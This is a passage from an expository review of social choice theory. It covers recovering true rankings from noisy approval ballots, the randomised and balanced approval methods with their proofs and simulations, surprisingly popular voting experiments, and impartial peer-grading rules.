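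Other kinds of noise avoid the obstacle even when their parameters stay fixed. A Plackett-Luce voter fills the positions one at a time and picks each remaining candidate with probability proportional to e raised to its score. With scores between −b and b, as Hajek and colleagues assume, even the worst candidate has a chance of at least e^(−2b)/r of coming next when r candidates remain. Over the first half of the positions, these chances give it a probability of at least

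1 − 2^(−c), where c = e^(−2b),

of being approved when t = m/2. At b = 2 this is 1.3%, however many candidates there are. If the scores are evenly spaced, the true figure is about 8% in a large field. In a Mallows ranking the worst candidate has to get past m/2 others to reach the top half, and each one multiplies the probability by φ. A Plackett-Luce voter can pick it in a single unlikely choice.

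Neighbours in the true ranking are again hard to distinguish when there are many candidates, and the likelihood is harder to calculate. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, write the probability of an unordered top set as a sum over all the orders in which the voter could have picked its members, which is about 10²⁵ orders for a set of 25.

Real approval votes may not follow any of these models closely. In *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) fitted a model in which each candidate is approved independently, with its own probability, to 271 participatory budgeting elections. A single model of this kind was rarely enough. Mixtures of several, which allow for groups of voters with different tastes, fitted much better, as expected when votes express preferences as well as judgements. Neither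 the exponential bound nor its disappearance under another noise model is therefore a reliable forecast for such elections.

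## Letting the number of approvals vary at random

Ballots of one fixed size fail because they almost never separate neighbours who are far from the cutoff. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* solves this by varying the cutoff from voter to voter. Under *randomised approval*, the organiser draws a number t uniformly from 1 to m−1 for each voter and asks the voter to approve exactly t candidates. The organiser then sorts the candidates by number of approvals and breaks ties at random.

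Suppose five candidates, numbered from best to worst, face four voters who make no mistakes and happen to draw the sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Size drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | | | | |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Approvals | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The approval totals give the whole order. If voters make no mistakes, only a ballot approving j candidates separates the candidate ranked j from the one ranked j+1, so every ballot size has to occur at least once.

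The method is closely related to Borda's rule. A voter approves the candidate in position j of their private ranking if t is at least j, which is true for m−j of the m−1 possible values of t. The chance of approval is therefore the candidate's Borda points, m−j, divided by m−1. A randomised ballot in effect gives a noisy estimate of the voter's Borda scores without requiring the voter to put the candidates in order.

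The random draw adds some noise to the count. Garg and colleagues proved that, as votes accumulate, a random mix of scoring rules never converges faster than the single rule that gives each position the average of their points. When approval sizes are drawn uniformly, that single rule is Borda, so randomised approval can't converge faster than Borda would on the same voters' complete rankings.

### Proof of the polynomial bound

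The full order is correct if every candidate has more approvals than the next one down in the ground truth, so only neighbours need to be compared. Let a be the better of two neighbours and b the worse. A ballot adds 1 to a's lead if it approves a but not b, subtracts 1 if it approves b but not a, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged.

If a and b are g places apart in a voter's private ranking, g of the m−1 possible cutoffs fall between them. The ballot therefore separates them with probability g/(m−1), which is at least 1/(m−1).

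As in the proof for complete rankings, match each private ranking that puts a above b with the ranking that swaps the two, which is exactly φ times as probable because a and b are neighbours in the ground truth. Both have the same gap g, so a random cutoff is equally likely to separate a and b in either. The rankings with a above b have a total probability of q = 1/(1+φ), so a's average lead per ballot is at least

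q(1−φ)/(m−1) = (2q−1)/(m−1).

After n ballots, the expected lead is at least n(2q−1)/(m−1). Each ballot contributes an independent number between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality a fails to finish ahead with probability at most

exp(−n(2q−1)² / (2(m−1)²)).

There are m−1 pairs of neighbours. If this probability is at most ε/m for each, the whole order is correct with probability at least 1−ε. That is the case when

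n ≥ 2(m−1)² · ln(m/ε) / (2q−1)².

The required number of votes grows like m²·log m, whereas with a fixed ballot size it grows exponentially.

The voters do not all need the same accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the sum of the expected leads, so q can be the average over all voters. A group in which half the voters have q = 0.95 and half have q = 0.55 gets the same guarantee as one in which everybody has q = 0.75.

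### How many votes simulations needed

*Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* simulates elections with 50 candidates and 100 to 3,000 voters, where all voters in an election have the same q. Accuracy rose from almost zero to almost one within a narrow range of voter numbers. For 90% accuracy, 250 voters were enough at q = 0.95, 800 at q = 0.75 and 2,250 at q = 0.6. The proved bounds are about 37,000, 120,000 and 750,000 voters, which is 150 to 330 times as many.

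The paper does not explain the gap. Most of it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for every ballot moving the lead by a full vote in either direction. Most ballots approve both neighbours or neither, so they don't change the lead. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, accounts for this when voters are equally accurate.

Let s be the probability that a ballot separates a and b. When it does, it favours a with probability q. Garg and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong order for any such pair, and with these values their bound becomes

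(1 − s(1 − 2√(q(1−q))))ⁿ.

The inner bracket is at least (2q−1)²/2, and s is at least 1/(m−1). Requiring the result to be at most ε/m gives

n ≥ 2(m−1) · ln(m/ε) / (2q−1)²,

which is the published bound divided by m−1. For a fixed q, a number of votes of order m·log m is therefore enough.

The value of s can also be calculated exactly. Let r_d be the probability that a private ranking reverses two candidates who are d places apart in the ground truth. A candidate's expected position is one plus the expected number of candidates ranked above it, so the expected positions of candidates i and i+1 differ by 1 − r_i − r_(m−i). Dividing this difference by m−1 gives the average lead per ballot, and dividing that by 2q−1 gives s.

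In the middle of a long ranking, both r terms are close to zero, and the average lead is 1/(m−1) at any q. Less accurate voters make more mistakes, but they also place neighbours further apart, so a random cutoff separates them more often, and the two effects cancel out. With 50 candidates, about one ballot in 44 separates a middle pair at q = 0.95, one in 25 at q = 0.75 and one in ten at q = 0.6. The first two candidates and the last two are harder to order than a middle pair, because the average lead in each of these pairs is only about q/(m−1).

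With these values of s, one can estimate the probability of a wrong order for each of the 49 pairs and find the number of votes at which the probabilities add up to 10%:

| q | Published bound | Bound divided by m−1 | Estimate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36,843 | 752 | 340 | 250 |
| 0.75 | 119,370 | 2,436 | 780 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 746,064 | 15,226 | 2,300 | 2,250 |

The estimates agree well with the simulations at q = 0.75 and q = 0.6. They also suggest that the method scales well to more candidates. At q = 0.75, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 100 would raise the estimate from 780 to about 1,800, while the published bound would rise to about 540,000.

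At q = 0.95, the simulated figure looks too low. Even voters who make no mistakes would need slightly more than 250 ballots, because some sizes might never come up. A given size is missing from n ballots with probability (48/49)ⁿ, and the resulting tie is broken the wrong way half the time. The expected number of wrongly ordered neighbours is therefore ½·49·(48/49)ⁿ, which falls to 0.1 at n = 267. Mistakes increase the number of ballots needed, and the estimated accuracy with 250 voters at q = 0.95 is about 70%, not 90%.

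The figure of 250 has at least two possible explanations. It may belong to the balanced version of the method (described below), which the paper tested in the same experiment. Or the program may have broken ties by the order in which it listed the candidates. If it listed them in their true order, it broke every tie correctly, and the same calculation gives 90% at almost exactly 250 voters.

Most of these votes go towards ordering close neighbours. The paper leaves approximate recovery as an open question, but by a rough estimate from the same model, 50 voters with random ballot sizes would order about 98% of the pairs correctly at q = 0.75. If 50 error-free voters all approved 25 candidates, they would separate the top half from the bottom half but leave the order within each half to chance, so 75.5% of the pairs would be correct.

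### Dealing out the sizes evenly

Instead of drawing sizes at random, the organiser can assign each size to the same number of voters, give or take one. The paper calls this *balanced approval*. Without noise, it recovers the order of 50 candidates from 49 ballots, whereas random draws need 267 for a 90% chance of doing so.

In the simulations, balanced approval was considerably more accurate at q = 0.95, where there were few voters for the number of candidates and random draws left many sizes unused. At the two higher noise levels, accuracy was essentially the same. The calculation above gives similar results. At q = 0.95, five ballots of each size, or 245 voters, would be right about 94% of the time. At q = 0.75, balancing reduces the number of voters needed by only about 4%, because with 780 voters each size already occurs about 16 times.

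*Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* does not prove a polynomial bound for balanced approval. The proof for the random version relies on each voter's random cutoff, and Caragiannis and Micha saw no way to adapt it. They strongly believe that a polynomial bound exists when all voters have the same q, and they regard the simulations as good evidence for it. A short argument seems to prove it. With one voter for each number of approvals from 1 to m−1, the expected leads of a over b add up to the expected difference between the two candidates' positions in a private ranking, which is at least 2q−1. Hoeffding's inequality requires ballots to be independent but not identically distributed, so the published bound also holds for balanced approval whenever n is a multiple of m−1.

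The argument breaks down if accuracy varies between voters and happens to be related to ballot size. The paper warns that the most accurate voters might receive only very small and very large sizes, which reveal little about the middle of the order. As an extreme example, suppose 24 of every 49 voters have q = 0.95 and get the sizes 1 to 12 and 38 to 49, while the other 25 rank at random and get the sizes in between. An accurate voter then separates candidates 25 and 26 with a probability of at most about 1 in 4×10¹⁶, and the others provide no information, so no realistic electorate could order this pair. If the same people drew their sizes at random, the theorem would guarantee 90% accuracy with about 154,000 votes, and far fewer would probably be enough.

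Organisers can prevent this problem by shuffling the voters before assigning the sizes. According to the paper, a similar guarantee then holds, although the proof would need martingales because the voters' sizes are no longer independent. Organisers should avoid assigning sizes in order of arrival, since early respondents may differ from late ones.

### Are equal chances the best choice?

The paper suggests that drawing every size with equal probability is best, but it offers this as intuition, not a theorem. Under Mallows noise, equal chances are not quite optimal. With four candidates, q = 0.75 and equal chances, 45.6% of ballots separate the first two candidates, 48.7% the middle two and 45.6% the last two. If sizes 1 and 3 are each drawn with probability 35.6% and size 2 with probability 28.9%, all three figures become 46.2%. The slowest pair determines how fast the whole order emerges,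 so the second distribution is better when there are many votes, though by only about 1%.

With 50 candidates, the pairs at the two ends of the ranking again take the most votes to order correctly, so the best distribution gives slightly more weight to very small and very large numbers of approvals. If the organiser wants near-certainty at q = 0.75, this could reduce the number of votes needed by about a fifth. At 90% accuracy it makes hardly any difference, because most failures then come from the many pairs in the middle. Giving each number of approvals the same chance is therefore a sensible default, especially as the ideal weights depend on q, which the organiser does not know.

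If the aim is only to find a group of winners, the best single size under Mallows noise is at least as good as any mixture. Garg and colleagues showed that a mixture can be better under some other noise models, and found real elections in which mixing helped. They list 16 cases in which mixing two sizes gave a better result than using either alone. In eight of these, the mixture also beat the best single size.

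One of the eight is a 2019 participatory budgeting election in Durham with 21 projects, where the task was to find the top two. When voters approved three projects, the hardest pair to separate was the overall leader and the best losing project. When they approved four, it was the runner-up and that same losing project. An even mix of the two sizes made the hardest pair in each case somewhat easier to separate, but learning was only about 4% faster. Randomised approval is much more valuable for recovering a complete ranking, because a fixed size gives almost no information about the order of some pairs.

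### Other kinds of noise

The paper also leaves open how randomised approval performs under noise models other than Mallows. The link with Borda's rule partly answers this, since randomised approval recovers the true order in the long run whenever Borda would do so from complete rankings. A candidate's expected number of approvals depends only on its expected position, so it is enough that better candidates have better expected positions.

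The Hoeffding argument also bounds the number of votes needed. If the expected positions of any two neighbours differ by at least γ, then γ can replace 2q−1 in the published bound. In a Plackett-Luce model with 50 candidates whose scores are evenly spaced between −2 and 2, a voter orders two neighbours correctly only 52% of the time. But the smallest difference in expected position is still γ = 0.502, because the better candidate also does slightly better against everybody else. The bound for 90% accuracy is about 118,000 votes, almost the same as for Mallows noise at q = 0.75.

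How much randomising helps depends strongly on the noise level. With 50 candidates and q = 0.53, randomised approval is estimated to need about 10,000 votes, compared with 14,000 if everyone approves 25. At q = 0.6, the estimates are 2,300 votes with randomising and 850,000 without. An organiser who expects judgements as noisy as q = 0.53 gains little from varying the ballot size and would need a very large electorate either way.

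Later work on noisy approval ballots has partly moved away from rankings. In *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020) take the ground truth to be a committee and ask whether a voting rule can identify it. Their work therefore does not settle which distribution of ballot sizes is best for recovering a ranking.

### The ballots compared

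The next table compares the main ballot types for 50 candidates and q = 0.75. The figures are for recovering the exact order with 90% probability, except for the two lower bounds, which already apply at 75%.

| Ballot | What each voter does | Proved bound | Estimated votes | Simulated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | Judges all 50 and puts them in order | 76 are enough | 29 | |
| Ranked subset | Judges six and puts them in order | 6,150 are enough | 3,200 | |
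| Randomised approval | Judges all 50 and approves from 1 to 49 | 119,370 are enough | 780 | 800 |
| Balanced approval | Judges all 50 and approves from 1 to 49 | 119,370 are enough | 750 | about 800 |
| Fixed-size approval, t = 25 | Judges all 50 and approves 25 | 7×10¹⁰ are necessary | 2×10¹² | |
| One favourite | Judges all 50 and names the best | 10²² are necessary | | |

The sharper bound derived above reduces the 119,370 to 2,436 for both approval methods. The bound for ranked subsets assumes that every pair of candidates appears together equally often, while the estimate of 3,200 is for subsets drawn at random.

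Randomised approval needs about 27 times as many voters as complete rankings, but each voter has a much simpler task. A complete ranking contains an approval ballot for every cutoff, so 29 rankings contain 1,421 approval ballots. Randomised approval needs fewer ballots than that because each comes from a different voter, and the voters make mistakes independently.

Randomised approval needs about a quarter as many voters as ranked subsets, but more reading in total. If 780 voters each look at all 50 candidates, they make 39,000 readings, while 3,200 voters who each rank six candidates make 19,200. Looking through 50 photographs or short project titles may be easy enough, but reading 50 exam papers is unrealistic, even for a voter who has to approve only one.

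The workload also varies between voters, since picking one favourite out of 50 takes less effort than dividing the field in half. An organiser can reduce the work by asking voters who draw a large number to mark the candidates they reject instead. A voter who draws 47 would strike out the worst three. Voters then mark about 13 candidates on average instead of 25, and the organiser receives the same information as long as voters use the same private ranking to reject as they would to approve.

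## What experiments with people show about ballot formats

The vote counts estimated for 50 candidates depend on the assumption that people make mistakes as the Mallows model predicts. Mao, Procaccia and Chen tested this in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013) with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers ranked sets of four dot pictures or four sliding puzzles, the same tasks as in Procaccia and Shah's data, and the researchers varied the difficulty. At the hardest level the four pictures had 200, 203, 206 and 209 dots, and at the easiest they had 200, 209, 218 and 227. About 1,300 people produced some 6,400 rankings.

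The researchers then merged ten rankings at a time. In simulations with Mallows noise, plurality had been the worst rule for finding the best object, and Borda one of the better ones. With real people, Borda was often among the rules that made the most mistakes about the best object, and plurality was never the worst. The results for the full order were closer to the simulations. Borda did about as well as Kemeny, while plurality and Maximin (also called Minimax) made clearly more mistakes. Everybody submitted a complete ranking, so the experiment compares merging rules, not ballot formats. The first choice in a careful ranking may be more reliable than a single name given quickly.

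### Asking voters to predict the other votes

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the *surprisingly popular* method to correct such errors. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

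Suppose 60% of people say "yes" and expect 90% to say "yes", while 40% say "no" and expect 60% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 78%, but only 60% say "yes", so the method selects "no". With two answers, the published formula reduces to a majority vote in which each vote is weighted by the share of people the voter expects to disagree. "Yes" gets 60 × 0.1 = 6 and "no" gets 40 × 0.6 = 24.

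Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, too many for people to predict what percentage of voters will choose each. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues therefore asked people to predict only the most common top choice or the most common order, and applied surprisingly popular voting to one pair of items at a time (*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, 2021). The 720 workers ranked sets of four countries by population, films by box-office earnings, or paintings by auction price. Individual votes and predictions were both about as accurate as random guesses, but combining them gave significantly better results than either alone.

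Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, used the same three subjects to recover longer rankings from small subsets. Each subject had 36 items, and each of 432 workers saw five at a time, spaced six places apart in the true order. This gave 12 subsets per subject. Sixteen workers answered each question in each of nine ballot formats. A vote could be the best item, the best two, the best three or a full ranking, and most formats also included a prediction.

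The researchers converted the predictions into numbers using two fixed settings. As they describe it, a vote on a pair counts double if the voter expects others to choose the opposite order. They merged the answers in two ways. *Partial-SP* uses votes and predictions to rank each subset, then merges the 12 subset rankings with an ordinary voting rule. *Aggregated-SP* merges the votes first, then applies the predictions. Partial-SP was significantly more accurate, perhaps because it corrects mistakes before they affect the rest of the ranking.

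### Accuracy by format

In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) published the answers from both experiments as one data set of 12,384 responses from 1,152 participants. They measured accuracy by the Kendall correlation τ, which is 1 for the true order and 0 on average for a random one. The share of pairs in the right order is (1+τ)/2.

In the experiment with sets of four, there were 50 items per subject. When people ranked the items and also predicted the most common ranking, the correlations for the full order were as follows:

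| Merging rule | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Copeland | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.62 |

For Copeland, this is an increase from about 57% to 77% of pairs. The next table shows Copeland's results for subsets of five from 36 items, for both the full order and the order within the subsets.

| Vote | Prediction | Full order, votes alone | Full order, with predictions | Within subsets, votes alone | Within subsets, with predictions |
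|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best item | Best item | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Best item | Best three | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Best item | Ranking | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Best two | Best two | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Best three | Ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ranking | Best item | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Ranking | Ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Approval sets did about as well as rankings. The 2024 paper found no significant difference under Partial-SP among the three most accurate formats, including one in which voters only approve two candidates and name two in their prediction. A fixed ballot size does little harm with such short lists. With five candidates, the exponential lower bound on the number of votes fixed-size approval needs is below one for any φ above 0.4.

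Adding detail to predictions also seems to help more than adding detail to votes. Naming the best item and predicting a ranking gave 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ranking the items and predicting the best one.

### Reasons to doubt the highest figures

The spacing of the subsets makes some of these results hard to explain. Two items can share a subset only if their true positions differ by a multiple of six. The 36 items therefore form six separate groups, one of which contains items 1, 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31, and no ballot compares items from different groups.

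If all 12 subset rankings were correct, Copeland would tie the six best items with each other, the next six with each other, and so on. If the program breaks these ties at random, the expected correlation is 0.86, so the published 0.85 is almost the maximum, even though the subset rankings contained mistakes. Borda should do much worse, because items 7 to 12 are each in two subsets and items 1 to 6 are each in only one, so adding up points puts items 7 to 12 on top. Correct subset rankings would give Borda a correlation of 0.63, but the published figures reach 0.70.

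The problem is greatest for Maximin. An item scores zero if one rival beats it in every ranking that includes both, so at least 30 of the 36 items would tie at zero. With random tie-breaking, the expected correlation is at most 0.29, but the published maximum is 0.92. The most likely explanation is that the program left tied items in the order it had listed them, and that this order was close to the true one. That would also explain why Maximin reaches about 0.40 from votes alone in nearly every format, even though the same votes are barely better than chance within subsets.

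Tied scores across groups do not affect the results within subsets, but those results may have another problem. The 2024 paper's pseudocode converts predictions differently from its text, in a way that favours whichever item of a pair the program names first. If all voters expect others to agree with them, the item named first wins with only three of 16 votes. The formula that built the subsets lists the items from best to worst. If the program also named them in that order, some of the accuracy would come from the program rather than the voters. Rerunning the public data with the items in random order would settle both questions. Until then, the figures are weak evidence for the size of the gain, and the ranking of the formats is also uncertain.

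Organisers could not copy the design anyway, because spacing items six places apart requires knowing the true order.

### When the majority misleads

The 2024 paper models voters as a few experts and many non-experts. Rankings from both groups follow Mallows models around the same ground truth, with a low φ for experts and a high φ for non-experts. The researchers estimated that fewer than 20% of the workers were experts. A follow-up, *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024), found that adding an intermediate group described the same workers better.

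Let p be the share of experts, and write φ_E and φ_N for the noise of the two groups. A randomly chosen voter then orders two neighbours correctly with probability

p/(1+φ_E) + (1−p)/(1+φ_N).

With 15% experts, φ_E = 0.15 and φ_N = 0.9, this is 58%. The majority is therefore right if there are enough voters, as it is whenever both values of φ are below 1. When some voters are experts and the rest guess, more voters are needed, but the majority still reaches the right answer.

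The majority misleads only if the non-experts lean away from the truth (φ_N > 1). At φ_N = 1.5, they get 60% of neighbouring pairs wrong, and the majority is wrong unless more than 21% of voters are experts. With fewer experts, adding voters makes the wrong order more likely to win. The guarantees for pairwise majorities and approval counts assume that voters lean towards the truth on average, so they do not apply in that case.

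It is not clear which case describes the workers. In the 2024 experiment, even when people ranked five countries by population, merging their votes alone put only 57% of the pairs in the correct order. On a similar question, merging the votes of visitors to the Patras exhibition with Borda got 80% right. The workers could earn at most a dollar for the whole survey, so many may have answered carelessly, which would make their votes closer to pure noise than to a shared misconception.

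### What the proof covers

Hosseini and colleagues proved that the surprisingly popular method recovers the true order of a subset under certain conditions. But their proof assumes that every ranking is equally likely to be the true one before the vote, which removes the benefit of the predictions. By symmetry, a voter who believes in ranking A expects to see ranking B as often as a voter who believes in B expects to see A. The predictions therefore cancel out in the formula, and the method selects the ranking that the most voters reported.

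Predictions are useful when people share a prior belief, such as that a state's biggest city is its capital, and experts know that others hold it. This case motivated the method, but the theorem does not cover it.

For a failure probability of δ, the theorem requires at least

k! · √(10k · ln(2k/δ) / μ)

voters, where μ is a lower bound on how often any particular ranking occurs. The factor k! appears because the version in the proof treats every possible ranking of the subset as a separate answer. It has to estimate how many voters report each one and what those voters predict. There are 120 rankings of five items and 40,320 of eight. For a total of five items and the mixture with φ_N = 0.9, a 90% chance of success would take about 28,000 voters, compared with 16 per question in the experiment.

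Even this number is too low, because the proof relies on a lemma in which the error of an estimated frequency shrinks like 1/n² with n observations. The error actually shrinks like 1/√n, and correcting this would increase the bound.

The experiments avoided the k! by ordering one pair at a time. According to the follow-up paper, the number of votes this version needs for m items can grow like m² instead of m!, under additional assumptions. In the paper's simulations, where 1% of voters were experts, the surprisingly popular method needed fewer votes than Copeland's rule to approach the true order.

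### How much effort the ballots take

The 2024 paper's measurements give little support to its suggestion that approval sets are easier for voters than rankings. Only one format, which combined three approvals with a predicted ranking, took significantly longer per question than the others, and workers rated all nine formats as similarly difficult. In the 2021 experiment, people took longer per question when asked for a more detailed prediction, but they did not report finding it harder. With only four or five items, ranking them may take little extra work once a voter has thought about each one.

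Participatory budgeting gives some evidence on longer ballots. In Boston in 2015, the median voter took 61 seconds to approve four of ten projects, according to *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020). A *knapsack ballot*, on which voters choose a set of projects that fits the budget, took 70 seconds. Voters had already seen the projects on the approval ballot, so a knapsack ballot would probably take longer on its own. Comparing four pairs of projects by value for money took 14 seconds. At that speed, comparing all 45 pairs of the ten projects would take more than two and a half minutes.

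Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, tested six ballot formats on Mechanical Turk and found that ranking projects by value for money was the slowest. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the experiment had 1,800 participants and that approving five projects did best on every measure, by a small margin. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, studied data from more than 150 budgeting processes and found that voters took longer over complex ballots but did not abandon them more often.

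These budgeting votes have no ground truth, so they show how much work a ballot takes but not how accurate it is.

### When voters choose how many to approve

In most approval elections, voters decide how many candidates to approve. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, argue that voters who approve fewer candidates tend to know more. For example, if people hear a recording and have to name the language, someone who approves only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also approves Persian and Turkish.

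In one of their models, exactly one of m answers is correct. A voter judges each answer separately and is right about each with probability p. The voter therefore approves the correct answer with probability p and each of the m−1 wrong ones with probability 1−p, so the expected number of approvals is

p + (m−1)(1−p) = (m−1) − (m−2)p.

More accurate voters approve fewer answers. With m possible answers, replacing the expected number of approvals with the voter's actual number, t, gives an estimate of the voter's accuracy, p = (m−1−t)/(m−2). This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The best weight for the ballot is ln(p/(1−p)). With six answers, a ballot with two approvals has an estimated p of 0.75 and a weight of 1.1. A ballot with three has a weight of zero, and one with four counts against the answers it approves. Ballots with one or five approvals would get infinite weights, so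 the researchers capped the estimate. A less extreme rule, from a different noise model, gives each ballot a weight of 1/t.

An assigned ballot size contains no such information. Under randomised approval, a voter approves 40 candidates because they drew the number 40, and they may be the best-informed voter. If all voters are equally accurate under Mallows noise, the most likely ranking comes from counting every approval equally, whatever the size of the ballot. Giving more weight to small ballots would only reduce the influence of voters who drew large numbers.

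Allouche and colleagues tested their rules on three existing sets of answers from a crowdsourcing study. People had to identify animals or textures from six options, or languages from eight, and could select every option they thought might be correct. For each ballot size, the researchers divided the share of ballots that contained the correct answer by the number of options selected. The result was lower for larger ballots, which they took as evidence that smaller ballots are more reliable.

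That test is weak because the figure would fall even if all voters were equally accurate. Under Mallows noise with φ = 1/3, a voter ranks the best of six candidates first 67% of the time and in the top two 89% of the time. Dividing each percentage by the number of places counted, one or two, gives 67% and 44%.

The accuracy of the merged answers is better evidence. The rule based on estimated p clearly beat a plain count of approvals for animals and languages, especially with many voters, but not for textures. The 1/t rule was slightly better than a plain count in all three tasks, mostly when there were few voters. Allouche and colleagues note that their approach can fail when voters approve a single answer without knowing anything, or when non-experts are overconfident while experts hesitate. All three tasks also have a single correct answer, so the results do not show that these weights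 would help recover a ranking.

### Randomised approval remains untested

Nobody appears to have tested randomised approval on people. The closest data are in SP-Rank, where each ballot format required workers to approve a fixed number of the five items (one, two or three). Analysts could derive four-item approvals from the workers' rankings by treating the top four items as approved, and then compare ballots of mixed sizes with ballots of a single size on the same questions. The votes in this data set were close to random, so such a test would reveal little about low-noise elections, where varying the size should help most.

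A proper experiment would need more candidates and more careful voters. It would also need to test whether people can follow an unusual instruction, such as approving exactly 37 of 50 photographs, as accurately as they can pick a few favourites. The theory assumes that a voter's private ranking is equally accurate at every cutoff. If people pay less attention to the middle candidates than to the best and worst, the ballots meant to separate the middle candidates would be less reliable than they are in the simulations.

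## Peer grading and proposal review in practice

In peer grading and proposal review, the voters are also the candidates. The merging rules described so far treat each ballot as an honest estimate, but a student or applicant may gain from submitting a dishonest one. Outside simulations, organisers also have no true ranking to check the result against.

### Rankings or numerical grades

A ranking does not depend on how strict a grader is. If one student marks good papers at 90 out of 100 and another never goes above 60, their marks conflict but their rankings may be identical. But a ranking does not show how large the gaps between papers are or how good the bundle is as a whole. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* that a reviewer with ten excellent proposals still has to rank one of them tenth.

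For a rough estimate of when this loss matters, suppose true marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each student marks eight papers and always puts them in the right order, but some students are stricter than others. By the normal approximation used for Borda, averaging the marks is more accurate than Borda as long as the standard deviation of the graders' strictness is below about 15 marks. The organisers can also remove the differences in strictness by subtracting each grader's average from that grader's marks, although a paper in a strong bundle then loses marks. The adjusted marks would order about 95.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for Borda. The figure for adjusted marks assumes that a gap of ten marks means the same to every grader.

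In 2013, Chris Piech and colleagues applied numerical methods to 63,199 peer grades from Coursera's course on human-computer interaction. They estimated each grader's bias and reliability together with the true grades, and the corrected grades were closer to the staff's. Nihar Shah and colleagues argued for ordinal evaluation. In their experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, comparisons were usually quicker to collect and less noisy than scores, but each contained less information. In 2014, Karthik Raman and Thorsten Joachims tested ordinal methods on peer grades from a university class, judging the results against the staff's grades. The ordinal methods did about as well as numerical ones, although they used less information.

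Rankings are therefore not always more accurate. They are the safer choice when graders have no training and the organisers cannot calibrate their marks.

### How a grader can gain by misranking

In the design for seven papers with bundles of three, correct ballots give the papers 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points. The author of paper 2 ranks papers 1, 4 and 5. Suppose this student reports 4 > 5 > 1 instead of the correct 1 > 4 > 5:

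| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with honest ballots | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score after the false ballot | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Paper 2 now comes first, although its own score has not changed.

The possible gain is much smaller in a large class. With 1,000 papers and k = 8, a student can change the scores of only eight papers and so gain at most eight places. A student near the middle gains less than one place on average, because few papers in the bundle will be just ahead of the student's own. Ranking also limits dishonest grading. With numerical grades, the student could mark down all eight papers, but the points in a ranked bundle always total 36, so lowering one paper raises another. The temptation to grade dishonestly is probably strongest in proposal review, where one place near the cut-off can decide who gets funded.

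### Rules that remove the advantage

A rule is *impartial* if a voter's ballot cannot change that voter's own place. One way is to split the students at random into two halves of 500 and have each half rank the other's papers. The organisers then merge the two rankings by taking the best paper from each, then the second best from each, and so on, tossing a coin to decide which half goes first. A paper's final place depends only on the coin toss and its position within its half, which the students in the other half determine.

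The loss of accuracy is small. By chance, one half may contain more good papers than the other, which moves a median paper by about 16 places. Chance differences between bundles already move it by about 67 places, and the two effects together move it by about 69, because the squares of independent errors add.

Splitting does more harm when the aim is to select a few winners. If organisers choose 20 of 100 proposals by taking the best ten from each half, an average of 1.6 of the 20 best proposals are left out, even with perfect judges. With 200 winners from 1,000 proposals, the loss is about five, a much smaller share. Haris Aziz, Omer Lev, Nicholas Mattei, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Toby Walsh reduced this loss by basing each group's quota on how people outside the group rate its members. A strong group gets more places, but its members cannot influence their own group's share.

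Mattei, Paolo Turrini and Stanislav Zhydkov's PeerNomination does not divide graders into groups. Suppose organisers want to select 20% of the students, and each student ranks nine papers. Since 20% of nine is 1.8, every grader nominates their top-ranked paper and, with probability 0.8, their second. A paper wins if at least five of its nine graders nominate it. Since the number of winners is not fixed, pushing a rival below the threshold does not help the grader's own paper. However, the organisers cannot control exactly how many papers win. Using binomial probabilities, I estimate that error-free graders in a large class would select about 18% of the papers rather than 20%.

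For complete rankings, Anson Kahng and colleagues designed randomised impartial rules in 2018 and proved that they can closely imitate ordinary rules for merging rankings. Impartiality removes the motive for misranking rivals, but it does not give anyone a reason to read carefully or stop friends from helping each other.

### Rewards for agreement

Organisers can encourage graders to take care by rewarding agreement with other graders. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a grader one point for each pair of papers that another grader ranks in the same order and subtracting one for each pair ranked in the opposite order.

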